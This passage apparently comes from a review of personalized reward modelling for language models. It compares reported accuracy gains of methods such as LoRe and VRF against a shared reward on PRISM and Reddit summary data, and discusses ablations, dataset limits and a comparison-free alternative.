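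For real people, the gains in the table are at most 2.4 points, apart from LoRe's original result on PRISM. With 100 training comparisons from each known Reddit worker instead of 150, Bose and colleagues report a larger gain for LoRe, 66.2% against 60.0% for the shared reward, but Lee and colleagues found only 61.0% against 59.0%. LoRe's original result on PRISM is also hard to reconcile with other results on the same data. Bose and colleagues' results are close to those of Eldagla and colleagues until LoRe adds its personal weights. Fitting a single reward to everyone raised accuracy from 58.0% to 62.5% in the first study, and the shared direction raised it from 59.0% to 63.3% in the second.

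A gain of one or two points over a shared reward may not come from personalization. VRF differs from the shared reward in both its training loss and its personal weights, and returning to the ordinary loss lowered its score on PRISM by 3.6 points, twice its total advantage. A stricter test keeps the trained model and removes each person's weights or swaps them with someone else's. Eldagla and colleagues did this and found no benefit from personal weights, but they tested only linear rewards on one set of fixed embeddings. Lee and colleagues retrained the language model, which might capture differences between people that fixed embeddings represent poorly.

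More data of the same kind may not settle the question. Several studies rely on the same few data sets, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) again uses PRISM and the Reddit summaries, with the same limits on comparisons per worker. PRISM's participants judged different responses, so it is hard to tell whether two of them disagree or saw different text. Shenfeld and colleagues call for a large data set in which many people judge the same pairs.

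Comparisons may also not be the best evidence about a new user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks candidate texts for a person using only material such as their past reviews, with no comparisons. On three data sets, it matched the strongest of the low-rank and related reward models it tested, all of which needed labelled comparisons from each user. A method that learned from labelled examples did slightly better.
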